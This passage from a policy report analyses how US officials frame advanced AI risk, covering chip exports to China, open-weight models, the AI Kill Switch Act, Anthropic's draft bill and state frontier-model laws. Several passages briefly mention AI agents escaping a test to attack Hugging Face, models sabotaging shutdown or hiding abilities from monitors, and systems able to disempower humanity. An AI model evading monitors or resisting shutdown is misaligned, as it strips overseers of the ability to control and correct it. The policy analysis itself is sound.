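Still, people with the same job often disagree. When a House subcommittee on AI met in April 2026, its members raised topics ranging from pornographic deepfakes to military models that refuse on moral grounds to kill, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek*. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

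Technical knowledge may explain some of these differences. Beyer, Ted Lieu and Bill Foster, three of the members most worried about AI, have some technical training. Lieu has a computer science degree, and Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s. But all three are Democrats, so their party could also explain their views, and three people are too few to establish a pattern. Expertise is also scarce. The senior Democrat who dismissed Coxon supported a special committee on AI partly because it would spare other committees' staff from learning about the subject.

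### Local interests and money

Members of Congress represent districts and states that AI affects in different ways. At the April meeting, Burlison asked what districts could do to attract AI firms. Senator Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma told NOTUS that many Republicans were concentrating on the power plants, pipelines and data centres that AI needs. Chellie Pingree, a Democrat from Maine, worried about what she would tell constituents who lost their jobs.

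Members from the same state often disagree about AI, which suggests that local interests don't decide their views. In California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, Tom McClintock, a Republican, wants as little government involvement as possible, while Lieu wants to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Texas has elected both Cruz and Casar. But districts within a state vary a great deal, so a better test would compare each member's position with the data centres, electricity prices and jobs in their district.

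Voters' economic interests don't reliably shape party positions in other countries either. Workers whose jobs are easier to automate are more likely to support radical-right parties, but those parties talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do. Local interests probably matter more for particular projects. Voters of both parties mostly oppose data centres near their homes, and after Coxon's warning, Johnson planned a vote on a narrow AI bill about data centres.

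Campaign money is a popular explanation, but the public evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told NOTUS that AI interests were putting "a tremendous amount of money" into the 2026 elections and that this "obviously affects members of Congress". Campaign money would help explain why Democratic offices were so anxious not to appear critical of AI. But those offices may also have feared looking hostile to technology or weak on China, and several Democrats told NOTUS that they wanted to protect consumers without holding the industry back.

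A link between donations and votes would be weak evidence that donations change votes, because companies give money to politicians who already agree with them. Money can also influence members who receive none. A congresswoman who has watched a colleague face heavy hostile advertising may keep quiet about AI, and donation records would not show why. A better test would be whether members changed their positions after companies began spending in their districts.

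It is also no longer clear which policies the industry's money supports. Amodei and Altman want development to slow down, while the heads of Meta and Nvidia oppose a broad slowdown. Lobbying could therefore help a narrow safety bill pass, as Basu suggests. Companies have influence even without spending on campaigns, because politicians rely on them for information. Johnson's proposed summit would have brought together politicians and the heads of AI companies, and Basu mentions no places for independent researchers, unions or consumer groups.

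### Distrust of the people giving the warning

Many officials judged the September warnings by who was making them. Trump's allies among technology investors thought the largest AI companies were trying to frighten Congress into rules that would protect them from competitors. Then a news site, Pirate Wires, reported that a communications firm with clients in the AI safety movement had helped arrange Coxon's media appearances, although he had denied on Fox News that he was working with anyone. The investigation did not dispute what he said about AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Getting professional help with publicity doesn't make a warning false, but his denial, if untrue, gave sceptics a reason to doubt him.

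Michael had distrusted Anthropic since at least February, when he called Amodei a "liar" with a "God-complex" during the dispute over military use, according to The Daily Beast's *Rattled Pentagon Goon Melts Down on X After Snub by AI Company*. He was unlikely to sympathize with an Anthropic researcher seven months later. However, his job already gave him a reason to want AI adopted quickly, which was also what the dispute was about. The quarrel may have hardened his opinion without causing it.

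Officials who distrust AI companies draw different conclusions. Casar says that a few billionaires are racing to build something they admit they can't control, and he opposes relying only on auditors whom the companies pay. He therefore supports a federal agency and a pause. Sacks also suspects the companies' motives, but he concludes that government should leave them alone. The two men differ in how much they trust government, and that difference again follows party lines.

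The public shares the distrust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Because 73% were also at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, many people must take the warning seriously without trusting those leaders.

### Do officials follow public opinion?

If officials followed public opinion, most would want AI to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Roughly half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll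 finds* (2026). Trump's priorities are nearly the reverse, and 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

But the public doesn't offer clear instructions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China, so officials can cite the poll in support of either goal. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported that, a year earlier, nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Both findings help officials who favour the security framing make their case.

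Public opinion is also a weak explanation for the split in Congress because the public was already worried about AI when the parties were still cooperating. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, 72% of voters wanted AI development to slow down, and three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. A group that favours caution about AI commissioned the poll, and its questions differed from those in later polls. Even so, it is hard to see how a worry shared by voters in both parties could have divided the parties.

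Voters may matter more to politicians when an election is near. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was running for the Senate in Michigan, a closely divided state, said that Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development". He may have meant it, but he also had an election to win and no position in government to defend. For most politicians, the electoral reward is uncertain. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

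### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some supporters of the present-harm framing have a different complaint about the September debate. They fear that dramatic warnings about extinction distract people from bias, surveillance and lost jobs.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, in three online experiments with about 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, as a cause of immediate social problems or as a source of benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

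That is good evidence that ordinary readers can hold both worries at once, and it fits the AP-NORC results on human control and jobs. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who may hold both worries but have limited time to act on them. When Coxon resigned, the House had only four working days left before the November elections, and a day spent on superintelligence would have left one fewer for anything else. An experiment on officials would have to measure how they spend their time as well as how worried they are.

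The politicians who talk most about extinction also raise other problems with AI. Casar warns about superintelligence and calls for protection against mass unemployment and surveillance, while Sanders has campaigned against job losses and the spread of data centres. Both seem to have come to see extinction risk as one more reason to distrust an industry they already wanted to restrain.

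## Which policy instruments does each framing favour?

Officials usually turn a framing into a law by settling on a cause, looking for a point where government could interrupt it, choosing an instrument that works there, and giving the job to an agency. Two officials who disagree about the cause can respond to the same event with very different laws.

The three readings of the Hugging Face attack illustrate these steps. Officials who see a security breach would have a cybersecurity agency enforce a security standard for the company's computer systems. Those who see a loss of control would impose tests or limits before or during training, and would need an agency with its own AI researchers. Those who see a product failure can leave it to the courts without setting up an agency. An official who worries mainly about lost growth looks for the danger in the response to the attack, and may try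 to stop the 50 states from each writing different rules.

The choice of agency deserves more attention than it gets, because the same testing programme could turn out quite differently depending on who runs it. By autumn 2026 members of Congress had proposed at least four options for overseeing AI safety: the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new cabinet-level agency. Commerce also promotes American business, Homeland Security defends networks, and Energy runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants Commerce to do the work in public so that it isn't "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

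The table sets out what follows from the premises of each framing. Individual officials often depart from it.

| Instrument | Security | Extinction | Opportunity | Present-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Export controls** | For: they slow a rival | For, if limits apply at home too | Mostly against: they cost sales and market share | Little at stake, except surveillance abroad |
| **Security rules for model weights** | For: theft arms attackers and erases a lead | For: nobody can recall a stolen model | Acceptable if cheap, since they protect company property | Little at stake |
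| **Testing before release** | For: it finds hacking and weapons skills | For, but too late if the danger arises in training | Against if it delays products | For, if the tests cover bias and safety for users |
| **Audits** | For, with secret results | For: companies shouldn't mark their own work | Against if costly or duplicated | For, with public results |
| **Incident reporting** | For: it warns defenders | For: it gives early warning of loss of control | Acceptable if light and confidential | For, if victims can see the reports |
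| **Shutdown duties** | For: they can stop an attack in progress | For, but they may fail against a very capable system | Split: cheap to maintain, costly if officials overuse them | For, if they cover harmful everyday systems |
| **Liability** | Weak: foreign attackers won't pay | Weak: no court sits after extinction | Existing law is enough | Strongly for: it compensates people |
| **Licensing** | Split: it keeps dangerous models from attackers but slows the leader | For: developers need permission before the danger exists | Strongly against: it protects large firms | For in sensitive uses such as policing |
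| **Pause or ban** | Against, unless rivals stop too | For | Against | Split: for bans on particular uses |
| **Subsidies** | For chips, energy and defence | Against for more capable AI, for safety research | Split between the market and industrial versions | Against without conditions on jobs and communities |
| **Preemption** | Split: one rule is simpler, but a weak one helps attackers | Against, unless the federal rule is strong | Strongly for | Against: it removes state protections |
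| **Treaties** | Split: useful against terrorists, hard to verify with rivals | Strongly for: one country can't remove the risk alone | Against if they limit development | For, if they protect rights |

Many of the entries are conditional, and most of the political argument is about the conditions. Incident reporting comes closest to having support from every side, but people want the reports for different purposes.

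Disagreement about when to act explains several of the other differences. Carvão and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, set out in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is part of everyday life and hard to change. People who fear extinction would rather act too early because they don't expect a second chance, while those who stress opportunity expect to be able to repair most mistakes and would rather act late.

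The dispute over licensing draws on the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that regulation tends to serve the firms it regulates, since each firm has far more at stake than any one voter and so lobbies harder. His theory supports the worry that licences would protect today's leading AI companies from newcomers. But it also predicts that companies will lobby for weak federal rules that override stronger state ones, so it gives no particular support to such preemption.

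Governments also use whatever instruments they already have. In June 2026, well before Congress had agreed on any power to stop a model, Washington made Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic said the cause was a restriction under export-control law, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The government had used a law meant to keep technology away from foreigners to shut off an American product.

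### Chip sales to China

A frontier model needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are also physical objects, so customs officers can stop them more easily than they can stop software. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the best.

American policy on selling advanced chips to China has changed several times. In 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for certain advanced chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In 2025 the Trump administration first blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and then allowed it. That December, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. Under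 a January 2026 rule, officials decide on applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to conditions on security and domestic supply. Nvidia is still barred from selling its most advanced chips to China.

American rules allowed sales of the H200 to China, but Beijing discouraged them. Nvidia disclosed in August that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). In November it announced that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and some other chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned amid a scandal over his relationship with an executive at a customer that American investigators suspect of smuggling chips. He was back in his job within 11 days, and in the first week of December he defended chip sales before committees of both chambers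 of Congress.

The security argument for refusing to sell chips to China is that computing power limits how many models a country can train and how widely it can use them. China can't yet make enough good chips, so each one it fails to buy slows it down. Chips are scarce everywhere, so an American data centre can use that chip instead. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there would be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence and that the door to China "must be slammed shut". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, saying that she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

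The main practical problem with this argument is leakage. Huang told Scott he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Scott also mentioned reports that Chinese developers rent advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet, which doesn't require any chips to enter China. Opponents of export controls can take this as proof that the controls don't work, and supporters as proof that nobody has enforced them. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, took the second view. He said Nvidia had probably run its controls like a maker of chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Leaky controls can still be useful, because smugglers charge more than Nvidia and can't easily deliver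 tens of thousands of chips at a time. How useful they are depends on how many chips get through, which is hard to measure.

Huang's case for selling chips to China is partly commercial, since he puts the country's AI market at $50 billion. He also argues strategically that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips will depend on American technology. If they can't buy the chips, he adds, Chinese companies such as Huawei will have both the motive and the customers to develop their own. Huang accepts that security requires some limits on sales, but thinks America is stronger when its companies compete within them. The financier Louis-Vincent Gave compared the strategy to a drug dealer's, since getting customers hooked gives the seller power over them.

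Dario Amodei used the same metaphor in January 2026 to reject the idea. He wrote that the United States cannot get China "addicted" to American chips, because the Chinese government is determined to have its own chip industry whatever Washington does. In his view, selling China chips while it builds that industry just gives it a boost. Amodei has a commercial interest too, since Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, but Beijing's limits on H200 purchases are good evidence for his premise. A government that turns down chips it could have bought is unlikely to become dependent on them. The limits also weaken the claim that American restrictions are what drive Chinese chipmaking, because Beijing is protecting its chipmakers even when Washington allows the sale.

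Refusing to sell chips to China may not do much good. If Beijing can turn down the H200, it may need American chips less than supporters of the controls believe, and the American decision may matter less than either side in Washington assumes. The 25% payment to the Treasury is harder to defend on security grounds, because it doesn't make a chip that would help the Chinese military any less dangerous.

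People who fear extinction worry about dangerous training runs in any country, and they care about chips because computing power is one of the few inputs to advanced AI that governments can count. Refusing to sell chips to China reduces the number of places where someone might build an uncontrollable system. But if the chips go to American data centres instead, it does nothing about the risk in the United States, where such a system is most likely to be built. It could also make an agreement with China harder to reach, if Beijing concludes that the aim is to defeat it.

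The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It would also bar exports of advanced chips to any country without laws that protect workers and protect humanity from existential risk. Neither Scott nor Huang would accept that rule, because the United States might then refuse chips to an ally with weak AI laws and sell them to China if China's laws were good enough.

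If a Chinese company applied to buy 100,000 H200s, an official worried about security would ask whether the Chinese army could use them. One who wanted exports would ask who would supply the company if Nvidia didn't. One worried about extinction would ask who would supervise the training runs, and would ask the same about an American buyer.

### Openly released model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish them, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and change it. Publication is permanent. Anthropic was able to ban the GTG-1002 hackers, but a developer can't ban people from using published weights or keep the safeguards in place.

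Concern for national security can lead officials to opposite policies on open-weight models. Open weights are an obvious problem for officials who worry about attackers, which gives them a reason to restrict American open models. Officials who worry about rivals have a reason to fund those models, because the two leading downloadable models that AISI tested are Chinese, and much of the world may build its software on Chinese models if American companies stop publishing weights.

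Supporters of the opportunity framing like open weights because small firms can adapt a model without a large company's permission. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also argues for openness on security grounds. After the attack on his company, he called for "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). People concerned about present harms are divided, because open models let outside researchers check for bias but can also be used to make abusive images.

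The extinction argument depends heavily on how capable the model is. Nobody has shown that any of today's open models could escape human control, but if a future one could, no government would be able to withdraw it. This framing therefore supports openness up to some level of capability and a firm ban above it, which requires testing models before release.

Congress has hardly dealt with open-source AI. A bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count releasing an open-source system as deployment, so the developer would have to take part in Energy Department testing before release and hand over the weights and code on request. Fines would start at $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. But American law can't bind the Chinese developers who publish the leading open models.

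### Three proposals in Congress

The three proposals below rest on different views of the problem. Sanders and Greg Casar think the technology itself may be uncontrollable, so they want to stop it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran expect development to continue and want a way to halt systems that go wrong. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, working with Ted Cruz, want developers to show that they are being careful.

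| | Sanders-Casar ban | Lieu-Moran AI Kill Switch Act | Thune-Klobuchar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Any person or entity that develops or deploys superintelligence, plus developers of advanced AI during a pause | Companies that offer others access to a system that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | AI developers, with details under negotiation |
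| **What is required** | No superintelligence, and no advanced development until a new agency has rules and a review process | The ability to restrict, suspend or shut down the system, and reports of incidents within 15 days | Proof of reasonable precautions when the commerce secretary asks, and access for government testers |
| **Who can stop a model** | The new agency | The homeland security secretary | Government, probably with a role for federal courts |
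| **Penalty** | Dissolution for companies, up to 20 years in prison for people | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | None reported |
| **Status** | Announced on 3 September 2026 without the full text | Introduced on 23 July and in committee in late November | Unreleased in mid-September |

The definition in the Sanders-Casar proposal is much broader than its name. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to human-level AI than to superintelligence, and more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought that AI roughly like this already exists. If those researchers are right, the ban might apply to products people use today, and the new agency would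 have to supervise their destruction. The second part of the definition is narrower and fits the extinction argument better. It covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defends the pause partly by citing past pledges from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if they couldn't do it safely. The pause is a reasonable way to hold the companies to their word, but it would end only when a new cabinet department had set its rules, which could take years. The proposal also depends on foreign cooperation. It would make international agreements and export controls part of American policy, and without them the ban would stop only developers within reach of American law.

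The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the most detailed of the three and the easiest to check, would give emergency powers to the homeland security secretary, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency. If an incident has occurred, the secretary could order a company to slow, restrict or shut down its AI system. The company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and the appeal would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. A fine of $2 million a day would be severe for the smallest company covered, whose AI might earn $1.4 million a day, but mild for one that earns a hundred times as much.

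The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's public notice, so the dates don't support the critics quoted by Reason who see the bill as a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face attack. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, has better objections. He doubts that officials could use the power fast enough to stop a cyberattack, and he expects companies to do the required minimum and then stop competing on safety. The second objection applies to nearly any safety standard, though. Some builders only just meet building codes, but few people would abolish the codes for that reason.

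The bill's more serious weakness is that it might not have covered the attack that made it famous. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July attack began inside a test. The agents were also running on a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers technology a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but it leaves "other structured testing" undefined. The exclusion makes sense for tests that stay contained, since companies shouldn't have to report every bad result they deliberately provoke. Congress could fix the problem by specifying that anything affecting an outside system counts.

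The bill covers access through a hosted service or something similar, so it also seems to exclude a company that only publishes weights. That is sensible in one way, because such a company has nothing to switch off, but it means the duty applies where a shutdown is easiest and not where it is impossible. The secretary would have to review the definitions every year and consider how companies make weights available, so the department could try to close the gap.

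The Thune-Klobuchar plan is harder to judge because the senators hadn't published a text when reporters described it in September. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story, they were discussing a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering a power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court, and an override of state laws on some of the same risks. Nobody had settled what "reasonable" would mean. The duty's effect would depend mostly on that definition, because a duty to follow common industry practice would change little if that practice was poor.

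Thune leads Trump's party in the Senate, but he doesn't share the president's view that AI needs no new guardrails. According to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), he said that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" and that Congress could deal with the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. His plan is therefore meant to satisfy both the security and opportunity framings, with some protection against loss of control.

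None of the three bills had become law by early December. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Congress still had no consensus on the main ideas for a law or on preemption. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, when unfinished bills expire and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Lieu will then be in the House Democratic leadership, which should help his bill more than the other two.

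### Agreeing for different reasons

People can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. One person may want to protect an endangered species for its own sake and another because tourists like to see it, yet both can support the same law. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI. Researchers concerned with immediate harms and those concerned with long-term risks often treated each other as competitors. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups should work together on policies that both wanted and leave the deeper argument for later.

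At the December hearing on chips, for example, Scott and Warren both wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, although they disagree about the direction of American AI. Scott wants the United States to win the AI race, while Warren wants to rein in what she calls the unlimited development of AI.

The shutdown duty has an even more unusual mix of supporters. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, said in October that a pause would leave the United States behind China, and he wants Congress to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. At the same event he supported requiring a kill switch, MeriTalk reported. Lieu also opposes a slowdown. Yet according to Vísir's *Vilja tryggja að hægt sé að óvirkja gervigreindina*, the bill's backers include ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Guthrie thinks a kill switch makes a pause unnecessary, while ControlAI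 presumably sees it as a small first step towards much stronger limits.

Groups agree most easily on rules that require little of anyone. A Senate bill to develop voluntary AI standards and set up government testing facilities has support from the Software & Information Industry Association and from two groups that want stronger safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. An earlier version passed committee in 2024 without a recorded vote. Companies can support the bill because they would not have to follow the standards, and safety groups can support it because the government would learn how to test models. This agreement might not hold if Congress later made the standards compulsory.

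### Who reads an incident report?

Nearly everyone in this debate can support incident reporting in principle. But a bill must specify who receives the reports and what the recipient may do in response, and people's answers depend on why they want reporting.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the report would go to Homeland Security, and any non-public information in it would be exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information requests. The exemption suits someone who regards an incident as a security breach, because a public account of an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It is much less useful to a state attorney general or a customer who wants to know whether a company was negligent. It also excludes independent researchers, who might notice a pattern across companies that a busy department would miss. As a compromise, officials could receive the full report at once and publish a version without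 the technical details after the company had fixed the flaw.

The deadline also depends on the purpose. A 15-day limit is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to help in an emergency. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August, two weeks after the company's public notice.

Policymakers disagree most sharply over what action a report can trigger. In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, independent evaluators would assess frontier companies and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger. The danger would have to involve a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or severe injury of more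 than 50 people. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could stop a model by itself.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **What reaches the government** | The company's report of an incident, within 15 days | An evaluator's finding of imminent danger, within 72 hours |
| **Who receives it** | Homeland Security | Commerce |
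| **What can justify a shutdown** | An incident that has happened, including sabotage of a shutdown or hiding from a monitor, even if nobody is hurt | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| **Who orders it** | The secretary, with appeals afterwards | A federal judge |

Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting officials' power to suspend its models, having lost access to two of them in June. But the fear that officials will abuse this power is legitimate, and judges can act quickly in an emergency. The threshold is the larger problem for anyone worried about loss of control. A model that hides its abilities from its monitors may be the best warning people get, and it might be very hard to prove to a judge that the model was about to hurt 50 people. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*,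 Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act that Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House.

Preemption causes a different problem, because the sides want different things from the same bill. Industry groups want one federal rule to replace many state ones, and may accept testing and reporting requirements in exchange. Many Democrats want those requirements and regard preemption as a concession. Such a bargain is more fragile than an agreement in which each side backs the same measure for its own reasons, since each has to give up something it values. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding substantive duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. By 19 November Trahan was proposing a federal floor instead, which states could exceed, and Lieu says he would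 reject a ceiling. A company that wanted a single national rule has much less reason to support a bill that sets only a floor.

Legislators can avoid some of these fights by leaving the details to officials. The Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security write the shutdown rules within 90 days and update each year who and what they cover. This makes it easier for legislators with different concerns to vote for the bill, since each can hope the department will share theirs. The secretary who would write the first rules serves a president who has called talk of AI catastrophe a hoax.

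## How have the framings shaped United States policy?

Presidents have made most American policy on advanced AI since 2023, because Congress has passed few laws on it. A president usually states the problem he wants to solve at the start of an executive order, but the policy tool he chooses matches that problem less often than you might expect.

### From safety reports to AI dominance

President Biden signed his main order on AI on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects from biological weapons to housing discrimination, but its main binding requirement for frontier developers was to report to the government. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any model was known to have used at the time, had to report on the training, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. Biden's legal authority was the Defense Production Act, which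 Congress passed in 1950 to secure military supplies from industry during the Korean War.

The order gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping novices make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Biden therefore responded to both misuse and loss of control by requiring companies to report to the government. Reports suit the security framing fairly well because agencies can use them to prepare defences. They do less about loss of control, because the order gave officials no new power to stop a model if a report alarmed them. Biden's team probably chose reporting largely because the Defense Production Act already let a president demand information from companies, and Congress had not passed a law written for frontier AI.

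Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the Federal Register (2025), and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute (separate from Britain's AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. But the centre went on testing models for hacking and weapons skills under voluntary agreements with developers. It also began to evaluate Chinese models.

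The AI Action Plan followed in July. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later summed it up as a call to find and remove onerous regulations. The plan also asked for tests of frontier models for national security risks, research into how models work internally, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. Trump's advisers kept much of Biden's security work but dropped the compulsory reports and most of what Biden had done about present harms.

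### Overriding the states

Trump's allies also wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators made the moratorium a condition for federal funding, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn led the effort to remove it, partly to protect state laws for children and musicians. The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. Still, the moratorium failed in a Republican-controlled Senate, even though most Republicans there agreed with Trump about winning the AI race.

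Trump tried again with an executive order on 11 December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a race with adversaries that American companies can't win under 50 different sets of rules. It also objects to state laws that push "ideological bias" into models, and gives Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example. A president can't override state law by himself, so Trump used indirect methods:

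- The attorney general would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary would list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard to replace conflicting state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.
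- Two presidential advisers would draft a bill for Congress that overrode conflicting state laws.

Limiting state AI rules would not affect China directly. It would help the United States in a race only if those rules slow American developers down, and Trump's order does not estimate how much they do. The order says the patchwork of state laws is hardest on start-ups. That is reasonable for laws that cover every employer or app, but it is a poor argument against California's and New York's laws on frontier models, whose main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

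The order also barred the advisers from proposing to override state laws on child safety, most rules about data centres, or states' own use of AI. These exceptions have little to do with the race. After the Senate vote, a proposal without them probably had no chance in Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework which, according to CityNews, called on Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI.

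### What the states did instead

States went on legislating. New York's governor signed a law on frontier models later the same month as Trump's order.

| State law | Problem it names | Duty it imposes |
|---|---|---|
| **California, frontier models (2025)** | Catastrophe: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
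| **New York, frontier models (in force January 2027)** | Severe harm from frontier models | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| **Illinois, employment (in force January 2026)** | Discrimination in hiring, promotion and dismissal | Employers must not use AI with discriminatory effects, and must tell workers when they use it |
| **Illinois, therapy (2025)** | Chatbots that act as therapists | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not make therapeutic decisions |

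California's and New York's laws on frontier models draw on both the security and extinction framings. They regulate the developer and mostly require documentation. The Illinois laws belong to the present-harm framing. They regulate the employer or therapy provider that uses AI, regardless of who built the model, and ban certain outcomes.

Framing has affected which AI incidents must be reported in California. The legislature was worried about mass casualties, so it set a high threshold, and state officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below it. A legislature worried about trespass or faulty products would have set a lower threshold.

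What states say about AI is a poor guide to the laws they pass, though. In *Regulating AI* (2026), Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues analysed reports from 18 state committees on AI and found that they consistently emphasised benefits over risks. Their discussion of risks was often cursory. Yet the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, and an earlier study they cite found that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Legislators can evidently praise AI's benefits and still restrict it, although the comparison is loose because committee members and the legislators who vote on bills are often different people.

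### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

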